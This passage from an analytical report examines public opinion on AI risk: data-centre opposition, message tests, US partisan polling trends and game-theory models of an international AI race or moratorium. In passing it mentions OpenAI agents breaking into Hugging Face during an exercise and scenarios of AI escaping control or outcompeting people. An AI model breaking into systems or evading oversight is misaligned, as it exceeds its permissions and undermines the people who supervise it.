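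In the British trial, anger was the only emotion that predicted whether people would act. Participants were also more likely to act when the harm was happening now, and when it affected other people they felt responsible for. This may partly explain why extinction is a difficult theme, since people usually need someone to blame to feel angry, and a future catastrophe has no culprit yet.

These results don't show that campaigners should try to make people angry, because the researchers randomly assigned the harms but not the anger. Someone who already resented technology companies would be more likely both to feel angry and to sign. PsyPost's *Moral outrage spreads petitions online* reports that petitions expressing moral outrage spread further but did not gather more signatures, which surprised Leach, a researcher on the petition study. Outraged wording may not make readers angry, or it may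 attract people who would rather share a petition than sign it.

### Data centres as a working case

Opposition to data centres is an example of action on a concrete harm. AP-NORC's *Public attitudes toward climate policy, technology, and the environment* (2025) found that 72 percent of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about AI's effect on the environment, including 41 percent who were very or extremely concerned. They worried less about the environmental effects of cryptocurrencies, meat production or air travel. In May 2026, Gallup found that seven in ten Americans opposed data centres near their communities.

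The number of American community groups organising against data centres more than doubled in the first three months of 2026, to over 800 in 49 states. In the same quarter, local opposition blocked or delayed projects worth about $130 billion. In one small Pennsylvania town, more than 1,800 people signed a petition against a proposed data centre, and the project did not go ahead.

Far fewer people joined protests about losing control of AI. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful systems, held its largest protest in London in February 2026, with about 300 people. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* puts attendance at a March protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco office between a few dozen and a couple of hundred. Signing a local petition takes much less effort than travelling to a march, which explains some of the difference, but a large difference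 remains.

Data centres are a practical cause to organise around because residents can see the site, know what they pay for electricity, and can find out which officials will vote on the plan and when. If a county refuses a data centre, its residents also avoid the noise and keep their water, even if the next county welcomes the project.

That last advantage makes data centres a poor model for joint limits on AI. A company that loses one site can look for another and train the same model there. If enough places refused data centres, a shortage of computing power could slow every developer that builds in the United States, but not those that build elsewhere. The opponents' demands also have little to do with controlling AI. A developer might satisfy most of them by paying for new power lines and recycling its cooling water, but its AI would be just as hard to control.

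Still, the local fights have brought AI into electoral politics. By October 2026, data centres had become prominent in major midterm races, according to the Los Angeles Times. Candidates questioned about data centres may find it harder to avoid questions about AI itself.

### Would concrete harms lead to limits on control?

Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners to start with the harms people already care about. They compare AI with environmental policy, where separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy supply eventually merged into one lasting cause. Concern about suicides linked to chatbots, for example, could lead to compulsory safety tests, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, which would also help against a system escaping control. But the researchers accept that a campaign might win only an age limit for chatbots and then lose momentum.

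Some people whose main fear is extinction agree with this strategy. John Sherman, president of the AI Risk Network, told Transformer that "we have to take side roads to get to the destination". He wants campaigners to approach parents worried about their children and neighbours worried about data centres. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First adds that Congress will pass AI laws one way or another, and the groups that organise will decide what is in them. On this view, a safety movement that stays out of popular politics will have no say in those laws.

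The commentator Anton Leicht thinks a popular movement is likely to drop extinction from its demands. Child safety bills and data centre bans attract crowds, but they don't necessarily make good policy. Leicht thinks the safety community's main strengths are expert credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and he fears a badly run movement could damage both.

Each side can point to laws that would fit its prediction, because some remedies for everyday harms would help with loss of control and others wouldn't:

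| Measure | Harm that might prompt it | Likely effect on loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing a local data centre | Noise, water use, electricity bills | Little, if the developer can build elsewhere |
| Age limits for chatbots | Harm to children | None |
| Retraining or income support | Job loss | None |
| Safety tests before release | Suicides linked to chatbots | Some, if the tests look for attempts to evade control |
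| Independent audits and whistleblower protection | Suicides linked to chatbots | More, if they cover systems that companies use internally |

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an exercise, so a law that applied only to publicly released products might not have covered them. People campaigning about chatbots and children have no obvious reason to ask for a broader law. Leicht's worry is therefore strongest when these campaigners write the demands alone, and weaker when people who understand loss of control help draft them.

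Hoes and Gilardi found that extinction headlines don't reduce concern about present harms. That doesn't settle the question, because Leicht fears the reverse, that concern about present harms will displace concern about extinction. Narayanan offers some evidence that the two concerns don't generally compete. He once accepted the distraction hypothesis but later said he had been wrong, partly because the ethics and safety camps had often benefited from each other's efforts since 2023.

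Grace (2026), in *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same*, questions whether job loss and extinction are separate issues. If agents with the wrong goals became better than people at everything, people would find it harder to get resources and influence. An AI that deliberately killed everyone would be an extreme way for this to happen. It could also happen through ordinary competition, because people get what they want by earning wages, investing, forming alliances, persuading others and taking part in politics, and more capable agents could beat them at all of these.

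Unemployment would then be only the most visible sign of a wider loss of power. Grace finds it implausible that humans would keep winning political arguments when nobody wanted to employ them. She allows that people could lose their jobs and survive if AI cared about them in the right way, and that a very capable system could kill everyone before most people had lost their jobs.

Her argument is persuasive about AI that replaces people at everything and has its own aims, but much of the job loss that people fear doesn't involve such AI. Ron Theusch, the Minnesota truck driver, pictured self-driving lorries running on the motorway day and night, which could happen even if the lorries did exactly what their owners wanted. Income support might be a good remedy for him, but it would not keep more capable agents under control. To turn his worry into support for a joint limit, a campaigner would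 have to persuade him that the companies replacing drivers are also building agents that could replace the owners. Neither the American message test nor the British trial examined whether people make that connection.

### Putting a real incident in the middle

The focus groups Engagious ran in July and August 2026 did try to connect present harms with loss of control. The aim was to develop a message that would win support for safety rules among both conservatives and liberals. Each round had separate sessions for conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Groups this small can't show how common a reaction is nationally, but they can suggest why a message fails.

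The researchers expected that starting with familiar problems would make listeners trust the script when it moved on to catastrophe, but in July this was not enough. The August script was more convincing. It started with jobs, data centres, children and privacy, then moved to the Hugging Face break-in, which horrified many participants, then to possible catastrophes, and finally to specific rules.

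This suggests that the choice between warning about concrete harms and warning about extinction may be partly a false one. The American message test compared warnings about extinction with warnings about jobs and children, so it could not show whether a warning about extinction works better after one about jobs. Engagious did present them in sequence, but it did not randomly assign participants, and the August script also acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction, which may have made the subject easier to take seriously. A better test would randomly assign people to hear about jobs, the break-in or both before hearing about extinction, and then offer them a real petition for a specific limit.

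The sessions also complicate the advice to talk about harms that affect people personally. The claim that AI makes people "dumber" did badly because participants who used AI didn't think it was happening to them. They were much more willing to believe it about children. That fits the British trial, in which people were more likely to act on behalf of people they felt responsible for.

### Did the events of 2026 raise AI's salience?

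To judge whether the break-in or the September warnings changed opinion, we need to know the earlier trend, and accounts of it conflict. According to one account of the Seismic Foundation's polling, the share of people concerned about losing control of AI fell from 67 to 36 percent in two years. Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work at the foundation, describe concern as steady at around 60 percent, citing the foundation's own 2025 survey and a 2023 British government survey.

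A change in what counts as "concerned" could easily produce a fall of that size. In AP-NORC's environmental poll, 72 percent were at least somewhat concerned, but only 41 percent were very or extremely concerned. Counting only the second group lowers the figure by 31 points, the same as the supposed fall, without anyone changing their mind. A difference in the question or the countries surveyed could have a similar effect.

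Concern therefore probably did not halve. The foundation's researchers know their own data and would probably not have called concern steady if the same question had shown such a large drop. But "steady" is also imprecise, because it compares different polls. Establishing a trend would require asking similar samples the same question in both years.

Internet searches are another rough measure of attention. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the 2023 extinction statement came out, but were low even then. An international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park that November made little difference. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when they rose after news reports about the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had confided in a chatbot. One family's story seems to have attracted more interest in regulation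 than years of expert warnings, though searching for regulation doesn't necessarily mean wanting it.

The Hugging Face break-in probably did less at first to raise the issue's salience than its seriousness might suggest, because most of the August focus groups had not heard of it.

The September warnings from the heads of the leading AI companies received far more attention. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a mid-September poll in which most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people and wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. In the Associated Press-NORC poll reported by the Los Angeles Times in October, 64 percent said AI was developing too fast, 27 percent said the pace was about right and 8 percent said it was too slow. People under 30 were more concerned than those over 60.

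These polls show widespread worry after the warnings, but they didn't ask people to rank AI against the economy or health care. The Argument did ask for a ranking, but before the break-in. So there is no good evidence yet on whether the events of 2026 raised AI's salience. If The Argument asked a similar sample the same question again and 15 percent of voters put AI in their top two issues, salience would clearly have risen. The pollsters would still need to ask those voters what worried them about AI, because the fights over data centres could have produced the same increase.

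## How AI risk is being sorted by party

If the events of 2026 do push AI up voters' list of problems, politicians will have more reason to take sides on it. Some already have. In September President Trump dismissed alarm about AI as a "hoax", while Barack Obama wanted Democrats to campaign on regulating it, according to PJ Media's *AI Moral Panic Demands Leadership, Not Pandering* (2026). A joint limit on AI has to survive changes of government, which becomes much harder once supporting it identifies someone with one party.

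### How a view becomes a sign of membership

An issue usually becomes partisan in stages. Leaders take opposing positions, the media report them, and supporters adopt their own side's view. Eventually the view becomes a sign of membership, and a supporter who disagrees may seem disloyal.

The PJ Media column illustrates the middle stages. It praises Trump's dismissal as leadership, compares the warnings with lockdowns, school closures and mask mandates, and then calls them "a form of digital COVID". A conservative who resented those measures can tell which side to take without learning anything about AI.

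Some early AI bills in American state legislatures won broad support from both parties. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) covers 2019 to 2022, when state legislatures considered more than 150 AI bills. It draws on a survey of 129 legislative offices and traces the debates over laws passed in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. The paper identifies four things that can trigger a party split: how politicians define the problem, which policy tool they propose, who joins the debate, and which existing area of policy the bill falls into. Early sponsors often avoided all four triggers. They relied on academics whom both parties found credible, and steered bills into areas where the parties weren't already fighting. Cooperation became harder as AI became tied to subjects associated with one party, lobbyists organised, and proposals grew stricter.

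The study probably makes the early period look more harmonious than it was. Its cases were all bills that passed, which excluded any that failed because of a party fight, and only about 2 percent of the legislators invited to the survey took part.

In *How Elite Partisan Polarization Affects Public Opinion Formation*, Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus (2013) tested how voters form opinions once party leaders split. They gave Americans arguments about oil drilling and an immigration bill, after first testing which arguments people found strong and which weak. Some participants also learned which side each party took and whether the parties were close together or far apart. When the parties were close, people tended to side with the stronger argument. When they were far apart, people followed their own party even if its argument was weaker, and they became more confident in the resulting opinion.

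A newer and larger experiment suggests otherwise. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023), in *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*, tested 48 messages on 24 policy issues, along with cues from Trump or Joe Biden. Rand told MIT Sloan (2023) that learning their party leader's position influenced people's attitudes but did not make them discount arguments against it. Brailey and Kelly (2024) reran the analysis in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)* and got the same result.

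Suppose, using invented figures, that Trump's opposition lowers Republican support for a pause from 50 to 44 percent, and that a good argument for one raises it by 4 points. If Tappin's team is right, support among Republicans who hear both will be about 48 percent. If polarised cues cancel the argument, as in the 2013 experiment, it will stay near 44 percent.

Both results may be correct, because the experiments gave different cues. Druckman's team told people how far apart the parties were, while Tappin's told them where one leader stood. Tappin's team also notes that it presented leaders' positions without the talking points that partisan media usually add. Trump's position on AI already comes with talking points, so arguments for a limit may do less well among his supporters than Tappin's experiment suggests.

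### The parties changed places

The best American record of party differences comes from a question that Pew has repeated since 2021, on whether people are more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. One signed number summarises each year:

party gap = percentage of Democrats − percentage of Republicans

A positive gap means that Democrats are more concerned. These are the figures in Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI and its impact* (2026), which counts independents who lean towards a party as members of it:

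| Year | All adults | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 31% | 45% | −14 |
| 2022 | 38% | 31% | 45% | −14 |
| 2023 | 52% | 46% | 59% | −13 |
| 2024 | 51% | 46% | 55% | −9 |
| 2025 | 50% | 51% | 50% | +1 |
| 2026 | 52% | 56% | 49% | +7 |

Between 2023 and 2026 the gap between the parties moved by 20 points, as concern rose 10 points among Democrats and fell 10 points among Republicans. The parties swapped places, but the national figure was 52 percent in both years, so the change was almost entirely partisan sorting.

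Concern about AI rose from 45 to 63 percent among liberal Democrats and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans, while moderates in both parties hardly changed. Party-cue theory would predict this pattern, because people with strong ideological views tend to follow politics closely and so hear their leaders' positions first. The timing mostly fits too, since the largest yearly shift came between the 2024 and 2025 surveys, when Trump returned to office. But the gap had already begun to narrow in 2024, and Pew's question can't show whether people were following leaders or reacting to something else, such as technology executives' friendliness with the new administration.

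The near tie in 2025 looked like agreement at the time, but a single survey can't distinguish lasting agreement from a moment when one party's concern is overtaking the other's. Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* called the near tie a rare consensus. Eom, Mackey and colleagues' *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also reported hardly any difference among 2,519 Americans surveyed in October 2025 about risks to society: 48.7 percent of Democrats and 47.0 percent of Republicans gave one of the two highest ratings. The paper described AI as a relatively nonpartisan issue.

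The partisan gap in expectations about jobs also reversed. In 2024, 58 percent of Democrats and 70 percent of Republicans told Pew Research Center that AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, a gap of −12 points. By 2026 the figures were 75 and 68 percent, a gap of +7 points. Democrats accounted for nearly all of the change, so Trump's influence on Republicans can't be the main explanation.

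### Why the polls don't form one line

In the September AP-NORC poll reported by the Los Angeles Times, about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans said AI was developing too fast. This gap of more than 20 points is roughly three times Pew's +7 from June, but it doesn't show that the division tripled over the summer, because the two questions measure different things. Someone can be equally excited and concerned about AI in daily life and still think it is developing too fast.

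An ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll of 2,545 adults from October shows how much the choice of question matters. These figures, from The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, all come from the same five days:

| Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk that people lose the ability to make decisions without AI | 68% | 55% | +13 |
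| AI is bad for society | 63% | 47% | +16 |
| High risk of human extinction | 40% | 24% | +16 |
| Opposed to a new data centre in their community | 81% | 58% | +23 |
| Federal government not doing enough to regulate AI | 80% | 54% | +26 |
| High risk of greater economic inequality | 66% | 36% | +30 |

To measure change, it is best to compare a new poll with an earlier round of the same question. Comparing the first row with the last would make the partisan gap appear to have more than doubled, even though no time had passed. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* compares rounds of the same question about worry over AI. The share of voters who were extremely or very worried rose by 7 points in the two years to December 2025, and by 10 points among Democrats and 13 among liberals. Pew also found Democrats moving in this direction.

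The order of the rows also fits the argument by Jacobson and colleagues about subjects that parties own. Inequality has been a Democratic theme for decades, and it divides people most. Hacking has no such history, and majorities in both parties saw a high risk of AI breaking into secure computer systems. Environmental harm looks more like inequality. In another AP poll, covered by Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, about two-thirds of Democrats but four in ten Republicans were highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment. A warning about loss of control may therefore divide people less if it comes with a story about AI hacking a computer system than with a complaint about billionaires or carbon emissions.

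### The same fear, a different remedy?

In mid-September Politico asked 2,064 adults how likely AI was to destroy humanity and what should be done about it. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) reports the answers for the left and the right, based on respondents' 2024 vote. Seventeen percent on each side thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, but 58 percent on the left wanted to pause AI development, compared with 44 percent on the right.

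The rest of the answers suggest that the parties differ over the risk as well as the remedy, even though the most frightened people are equally common on both sides. Another 26 percent on the left and 17 percent on the right saw a "significant" risk, and 29 and 27 percent a "moderate" one. In total, 72 percent on the left and 61 percent on the right saw at least a moderate risk. That 11-point gap is nearly as large as the gap over a pause, and the difference between the two gaps could easily be chance. The October figures on extinction also show a gap, with 40 percent of Democrats and 24 percent of Republicans seeing a high risk.

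People on the right were also divided over a pause. Forty percent wanted development to continue, slightly more wanted to pause it, and 16 percent didn't know.

Majorities in both parties support other remedies. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, found that 76 percent of Democrats and 64 percent of Republicans supported a formal government review of the most advanced models before release (Star-Telegram, *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*). In April 2025, Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues (2025) found that 66 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans supported strict regulation. In both cases, support was 12 percentage points higher among Democrats.

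Partisan gaps are about twice as large on questions about whether the government has done enough, perhaps partly because answering them means judging the Trump administration. A Republican can support a review of new models and still not want to tell a pollster that a Republican president has done too little.

### Trust follows the White House

In 2024, with Biden in office, 54 percent of Democrats and 70 percent of Republicans had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively. By February 2026, the figures were 74 percent for Democrats and 61 percent for Republicans, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). The Democratic figure had gone from 16 points below the Republican one to 13 points above it, a larger swing than the one in concern about AI, and in two years instead of three. People seem to have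 been judging who ran the government as much as any government's ability to regulate AI.

Confidence in companies also split by party. In 2024, 59 percent of Democrats and 60 percent of Republicans doubted that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly. By 2026, the figures were 65 percent of Democrats and 53 percent of Republicans. The national figure again stayed the same, at 59 percent.

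Individual companies' reputations have shifted in the same direction, though unevenly. In the Axios Harris rankings of 100 well-known brands, OpenAI scored one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and 12 points higher in 2026. Anthropic ranked 15th overall in 2026 and its scores in the two parties differed by only one point, so many Democrats must rate it well, contrary to the Washington Times's (2026) conclusion that Democrats now have almost no favourable view of AI companies. The small gap is also surprising because Trump and his defence secretary had earlier that year ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, over its refusal to allow their use in fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Even such a clear cue to the president's supporters evidently had not made Republicans rate Anthropic much lower than Democrats did, perhaps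 because many had not heard about the order.

Trust in foreign regulators also differs by party, which matters for international limits on AI. Tech Brew reports that in 2025, 54 percent of Democrats trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with a third of Republicans. Only 36 percent of Democrats trusted the United States to do so, compared with 54 percent of Republicans. An agreement between Washington and Brussels would therefore need the confidence of Democrats, most of whom did not trust the United States on AI, and of Republicans, most of whom did not trust the EU.

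### How far Republicans follow Trump

A party leader's position can influence voters only if they know what it is. *Trump and AI* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters from mid-September, found that 73 percent of Republicans put safety ahead of innovation in AI, while 18 percent put innovation first. Only 42 percent of Republicans said Trump puts innovation first, 28 percent said he puts safety first, and the rest were not sure. So most had not clearly registered that he had been publicly favoring innovation. Some may have assumed that a president they liked agreed with them. Republicans who want safety first and think Trump does too feel no pressure to change their view.

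The same poll found Republicans much less sure of Trump on AI than in general. While 77 percent approved of his work as president, 40 percent approved of his handling of AI, 18 percent disapproved and 42 percent had no opinion. By the ABC poll in October, 80 percent of Republicans who identified with Trump's MAGA movement approved of his handling of AI, along with 49 percent of other Republicans. As MAGA supporters make up about six in ten Republicans, that comes to roughly 68 percent overall:

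(0.6 × 80) + (0.4 × 49) ≈ 68

The apparent sharp rise from 40 percent in September probably comes from how the pollsters treated people without an opinion. Almost nobody is undecided in the October figures, and 69 percent of Republicans who had an opinion in September approved (40 out of 58).

Other Republican leaders send different cues. Seventeen Republican governors publicly opposed the 2025 attempt to stop states from regulating AI, according to Eichen and colleagues. In September 2026, Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser with a large following on the right, and Senator Bernie Sanders headlined a Washington event where speakers called for a much stronger response to AI. A conservative who distrusts technology companies can therefore oppose fast development without feeling that he has changed sides.

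Democratic leaders have not been entirely clear either. When Republicans tried again in late 2025 to block state AI laws, House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries avoided taking a position, according to Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks on AI* (2025). A poll for the campaign group Demand Progress found that 56 percent of Democratic voters wanted him and the party's Senate leader to fight the proposal. On that issue, voters had a view before their leaders gave them one, the reverse of what party-cue theory describes.

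Robison's *Partisan Influence in Suspicious Times* found in three survey experiments that a party's endorsement moves its supporters less when they learn that lobbyists or donors were behind it. This could weaken Trump's influence on Republicans' views of AI, because 74 percent of Republicans in the Demand Progress poll thought large technology companies had too much influence over AI policy. Opponents of AI limits can likewise attribute them to corporate interests, as Sacks did early on when he accused Anthropic of regulatory capture.

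The other result is less encouraging for campaigners who want voters to care more about AI. *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking?* examined how Trump's positions affect people's own. Respondents who cared about an issue resisted him when he departed from their party's usual ideology, but followed him more closely when he agreed with it. Opposing regulation is a familiar Republican position, so if AI becomes more important to voters, some Republicans who now ignore Trump's opposition to regulating it may come to share his view.

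### The "looming partisan battle"

In July 2026 the psychology news site PsyPost reported that a partisan battle over AI was on its way. The article, *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026), covers a study by Borwein, Magistro and colleagues in Public Opinion Quarterly, *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*. They asked 6,056 Americans and Canadians whom AI would help and hurt, with questions on prices, product quality and whether AI would assist workers or replace them.

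The researchers then used latent class analysis, which groups people who tend to give the same combination of answers, and found four groups. One group expected nearly everything to improve, while a sizeable part of the public thought AI would harm consumers and replace workers. People who saw AI as a threat preferred policies that delay job losses over policies that help workers adapt, such as retraining. These beliefs already lined up with political preferences, and Borwein and colleagues conclude that politicians could easily exploit the division.

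"Looming" is a forecast, but the study recorded opinions only once and didn't test what happens when a politician tries to exploit them. It also didn't cover loss of control. People who disagree about whether AI will lower prices may still agree that it should not escape supervision. The reversal in Pew's jobs question shows that even economic beliefs can change their party alignment within two years, so the division the study found may not last until politicians try to use it.

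*Causal Beliefs about the Economic Effects of AI among Politicians*, the Canadian half of this research programme, surveyed 1,100 local politicians and 5,510 of their constituents in parallel and found that the two groups had systematically different beliefs about how AI affects firms, consumers and workers. Party cues start with politicians, so where their beliefs about AI differ from their constituents', those cues may pull supporters away from views they would otherwise hold.

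An experiment that randomly assigned Americans to hear party leaders' positions on AI would show more directly how much of the sorting comes from cues. A registered experiment, *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization* (2026), comes fairly close. Between August and November 2026, the researchers planned to have participants reflect on their economic identity or another identity, then divide $100 among four organizations that deal with different effects of AI. This could show whether thinking of oneself as a worker, for example, changes one's priorities, but not how people respond when Trump or a Democratic leader speaks. The Russell Sage Foundation's *Tracking Americans' Causal Beliefs about A.I. in the Workplace* describes Magistro's plan to survey 2,000 Americans four times over 18 months about AI at work. Repeated surveys could at least show whether opinions change after leaders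 change their positions.

### Early sorting or lasting agreement

The strongest evidence of lasting agreement between the parties comes from two 2026 surveys by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, because 1,241 people answered both. From spring to summer, the share who said the government had done too little to regulate AI rose from 77 to 80 percent among Democrats and from 53 to 58 percent among Republicans (Annenberg Public Policy Center, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Changes that small could be chance, but there is no sign of the parties moving apart.

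Opposition to local data centres changed much more. In about four months, it rose by 12 points among Democrats, to 69 percent, and by 15 points among Republicans, to 54 percent. Trump strongly supports data centres, so Republicans moved against him on a prominent AI issue. Residents can judge a data centre for themselves, but few people can judge whether an advanced model might escape control, so they may rely more on leaders for that.

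In the spring round, Annenberg also asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled each of eight policy areas better than Trump. On AI regulation, 73 percent of Democrats and 8 percent of Republicans said she would have. This 65-point gap is very large, though Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) presents it as relatively little polarisation because it was the smallest of the eight, and those on immigration and the economy were about ten points larger. The result suggests that opinions on AI become nearly as partisan as those on any other issue when people are asked to compare two rival leaders, as they constantly are during an election campaign.

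Neither party has yet won the public's trust on AI. In October, 49 percent of Americans trusted neither party to handle it, 26 percent trusted the Democrats more and 19 percent trusted the Republicans more. The parties had been roughly level in April. Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* also found no clear advantage for either party in October, although 53 percent of Republicans had a favourable opinion of AI and 61 percent of Democrats had an unfavourable one.

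Age sometimes divides opinion on AI more than party does, depending on the question. In Annenberg's summer survey, 47 percent of people under 30 and 30 percent of those 65 or older expected AI to have a negative effect on the country, a difference of 17 points, while Democrats and Republicans differed by only 5. The same age groups differed by 4 points on whether the government had done too little, while the parties differed by 22. Women are also somewhat more worried than men. In the survey by Eom and colleagues, 51 percent of women and 45 percent of men rated the risk to society highly. Both parties include people from these more worried groups, so a leader who dismisses the danger will annoy some of his own supporters. CBS News' pollsters concluded in September that views on AI "don't closely follow age or partisanship", and that expecting job losses was a better guide to pessimism.

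Eichen and colleagues found that party had no significant effect on support for regulating AI once they adjusted for race, education, sex, income, ideology and age. But ideology and party overlap so much in the United States that adjusting for ideology removes much of the effect of party. Their poll was also taken in April 2025, close to when Pew's two lines crossed. Pew found that the change since 2023 came mainly from liberals and conservatives.

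On balance, the evidence suggests that Republicans and Democrats are starting to differ in how worried they are about AI and whom they trust, though they still agree on several specific rules. People often cite climate change as a warning that such agreement can end. Republicans are still divided over a pause, and most want more regulation than there is now, but they have become less concerned for three years in a row while Democrats have become more concerned.

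A change of president would help to show how deeply the parties are divided over AI risk. If a Democrat won the White House, Democrats' confidence in government regulation would probably recover and Republicans' would fall, the reverse of what happened after 2024. If Republicans also became more worried about AI, much of today's gap would reflect opinions of Trump's government. If they stayed less worried than Democrats even under a president they distrusted, the parties would have come to disagree about the danger itself, and each would have an obvious reason to repeal limits the other had passed.

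## How the race frame affects agreement between countries

Even if both American parties supported a limit on AI, it would bind only American developers until other governments accepted it too. Whether rival governments can agree depends on how dangerous they think racing is, what they expect to gain by winning, and how much they trust each other. The race frame, which presents AI development as a contest that one country must win, mainly affects expected gains and trust.

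### A game for two countries

Suppose two countries each decide whether to race towards more powerful AI or hold back. The numbers here are invented, as an illustration. Each country gains 5 if both hold back and 4 if both race, since racing costs money and neither gets ahead. A country that races alone gains 10, and the one it leaves behind gains nothing. But if anyone races, there is also a chance p of a catastrophe that costs each country 100, so both lose 100p on average:

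| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A: 5, B: 5 | A: 0 − 100p, B: 10 − 100p |
| A races | A: 10 − 100p, B: 0 − 100p | A: 4 − 100p, B: 4 − 100p |

Governments act on what they believe, so p is the chance they believe in, which may be far from the true one.

If B holds back, A gets 5 by holding back too and 10 − 100p by racing, so A does better by racing only when p is below 5 percent. If B races, A gets −100p by holding back and 4 − 100p by racing, so racing is better by 4 whatever the value of p. This is because B's racing already exposes both countries to the risk of catastrophe.

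Below 5 percent, each country therefore races whatever the other does, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Above 5 percent, the two countries are in an assurance game, in which each wants to hold back if the other holds back and race if the other races. They could then agree to hold back, but they could also end up in a race that both regret.

Both governments have to believe in the danger for either to hold back. If government A puts the risk, p, at 10 percent and government B puts it at 2 percent, B will race. A will then race too, because it expects to lose 6 by racing and 10 by holding back.

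They also need some trust. If A thinks B will hold back with probability q, then holding back pays A when:

q > 4 / (100p − 1)

The more a government fears catastrophe, the less it needs to trust the other government, but it always needs some trust. When p is 7 percent, A has to be 67 percent sure of B. That threshold falls to 44 percent when p is 10 percent, and to 21 percent when p is 20 percent.

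Verification makes secret racing less rewarding. If inspectors have an even chance of catching a cheating country early enough for the other to start racing too, racing in secret is worth 7 − 100p on average, halfway between the values of racing alone and racing together. Holding back is then the better choice once p exceeds 2 percent. With good inspections, even governments that aren't very frightened could keep an agreement.

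### When a moratorium is stable

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use a fuller model to challenge the common view that racing to superintelligence is always in a country's interest. Their two countries choose between racing and pausing. The result depends on how far ahead one country is, how much better it is to win than to lose, how uncertain the technology is, and how bad losing control would be compared with the benefit of winning safely. They find four possible "worlds":

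| World | Stable outcome | When it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Fear of being overtaken outweighs fear of catastrophe, especially when the countries are level |
| Trust | Both pause or both race | Both prefer a joint pause, but each fears the other will race |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | The leader expects to win anyway, while the laggard sees a chance to overtake |
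| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Catastrophe would be so costly that racing isn't worth it |

The invented game contains only Preemption, when p is below 5 percent, and Trust, when p is above 5 percent. Safe Harmony does not occur because a second racer adds no danger. If a second racer reduced each country's payoff by a further 50p, then once p passed 8 percent, a country would do better to hold back even if its rival raced.

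For two evenly matched countries, the model makes a joint pause stable when:

C ≥ ½ × (W / r) × (1 − e^(−r/σ)) − 1

C is the harm from losing control, measured in multiples of the value of a safe win. W is the winner's advantage, which is 1 if the winner takes everything and 0 if coming second is as good as winning. r is the risk that a racing winner loses control, which Roussel and colleagues set at 15 percent. σ, which they call technological uncertainty, measures how unreliably extra speed brings victory. They describe it as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but their formula assumes that someone always wins.

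With W at 1 and σ at 0.1, a joint pause is stable if leaders think losing control would be at least about 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. If they think it would be more than about 8.9 times as bad, pausing is the better choice even if the rival races. Lowering W to 0.7 or raising σ to 0.2 roughly halves the 1.6 threshold.

That is a low bar for a catastrophe that might include extinction. One likely reason governments aren't already pausing is that they don't believe the 15 percent, which Roussel and colleagues based on surveys of AI researchers, who will not be making the decision. The model also uses the same number for the danger of racing and for the speed gained by cutting corners, so a country that thinks racing is nearly safe gains little speed from it. A real government can believe that racing is both fast and safe. If the speed advantage stays the same and the believed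 risk falls to 2 percent, the threshold rises from 1.6 to about 18. As in the simpler game, much depends on what leaders believe about the danger.

The country that is behind in an AI race must fear losing control of AI more than the leading country does before it will agree to a pause. Suppose the leading country has an 88 percent chance of winning when both countries make the same choice. It will gladly join a pause because it expects to stay ahead, but the other country will join only if it thinks losing control would be about 3.6 times as bad as winning would be good. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China is behind, a moratorium depends more on how much Chinese leaders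 fear losing control than on how much American leaders do.

The model also treats each government as a single decision-maker that acts once and shares its rival's estimate of the cost. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge these simplifications, and expect that adding more countries would leave less room for a moratorium. Their evidence that leaders increasingly fear losing control is weaker than their mathematics. It consists largely of open letters, polls and official steps from 2023 and 2024, including President Biden's executive order on AI safety, which Trump rescinded soon after returning to office. Two of the seven researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, though anyone can check their formulas.

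### How the race frame changes the calculation

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that three ideas became popular among US policymakers after ChatGPT's release: that artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people at most mental tasks) was near, that it would arrive suddenly, and that the first country to build it would gain lasting dominance. Lasting dominance is worth much more than an ordinary technological lead. In the invented game, raising the reward for being the only one to race from 10 to 20 raises the level of risk at which holding back can be worthwhile from 5 percent to 15 percent.

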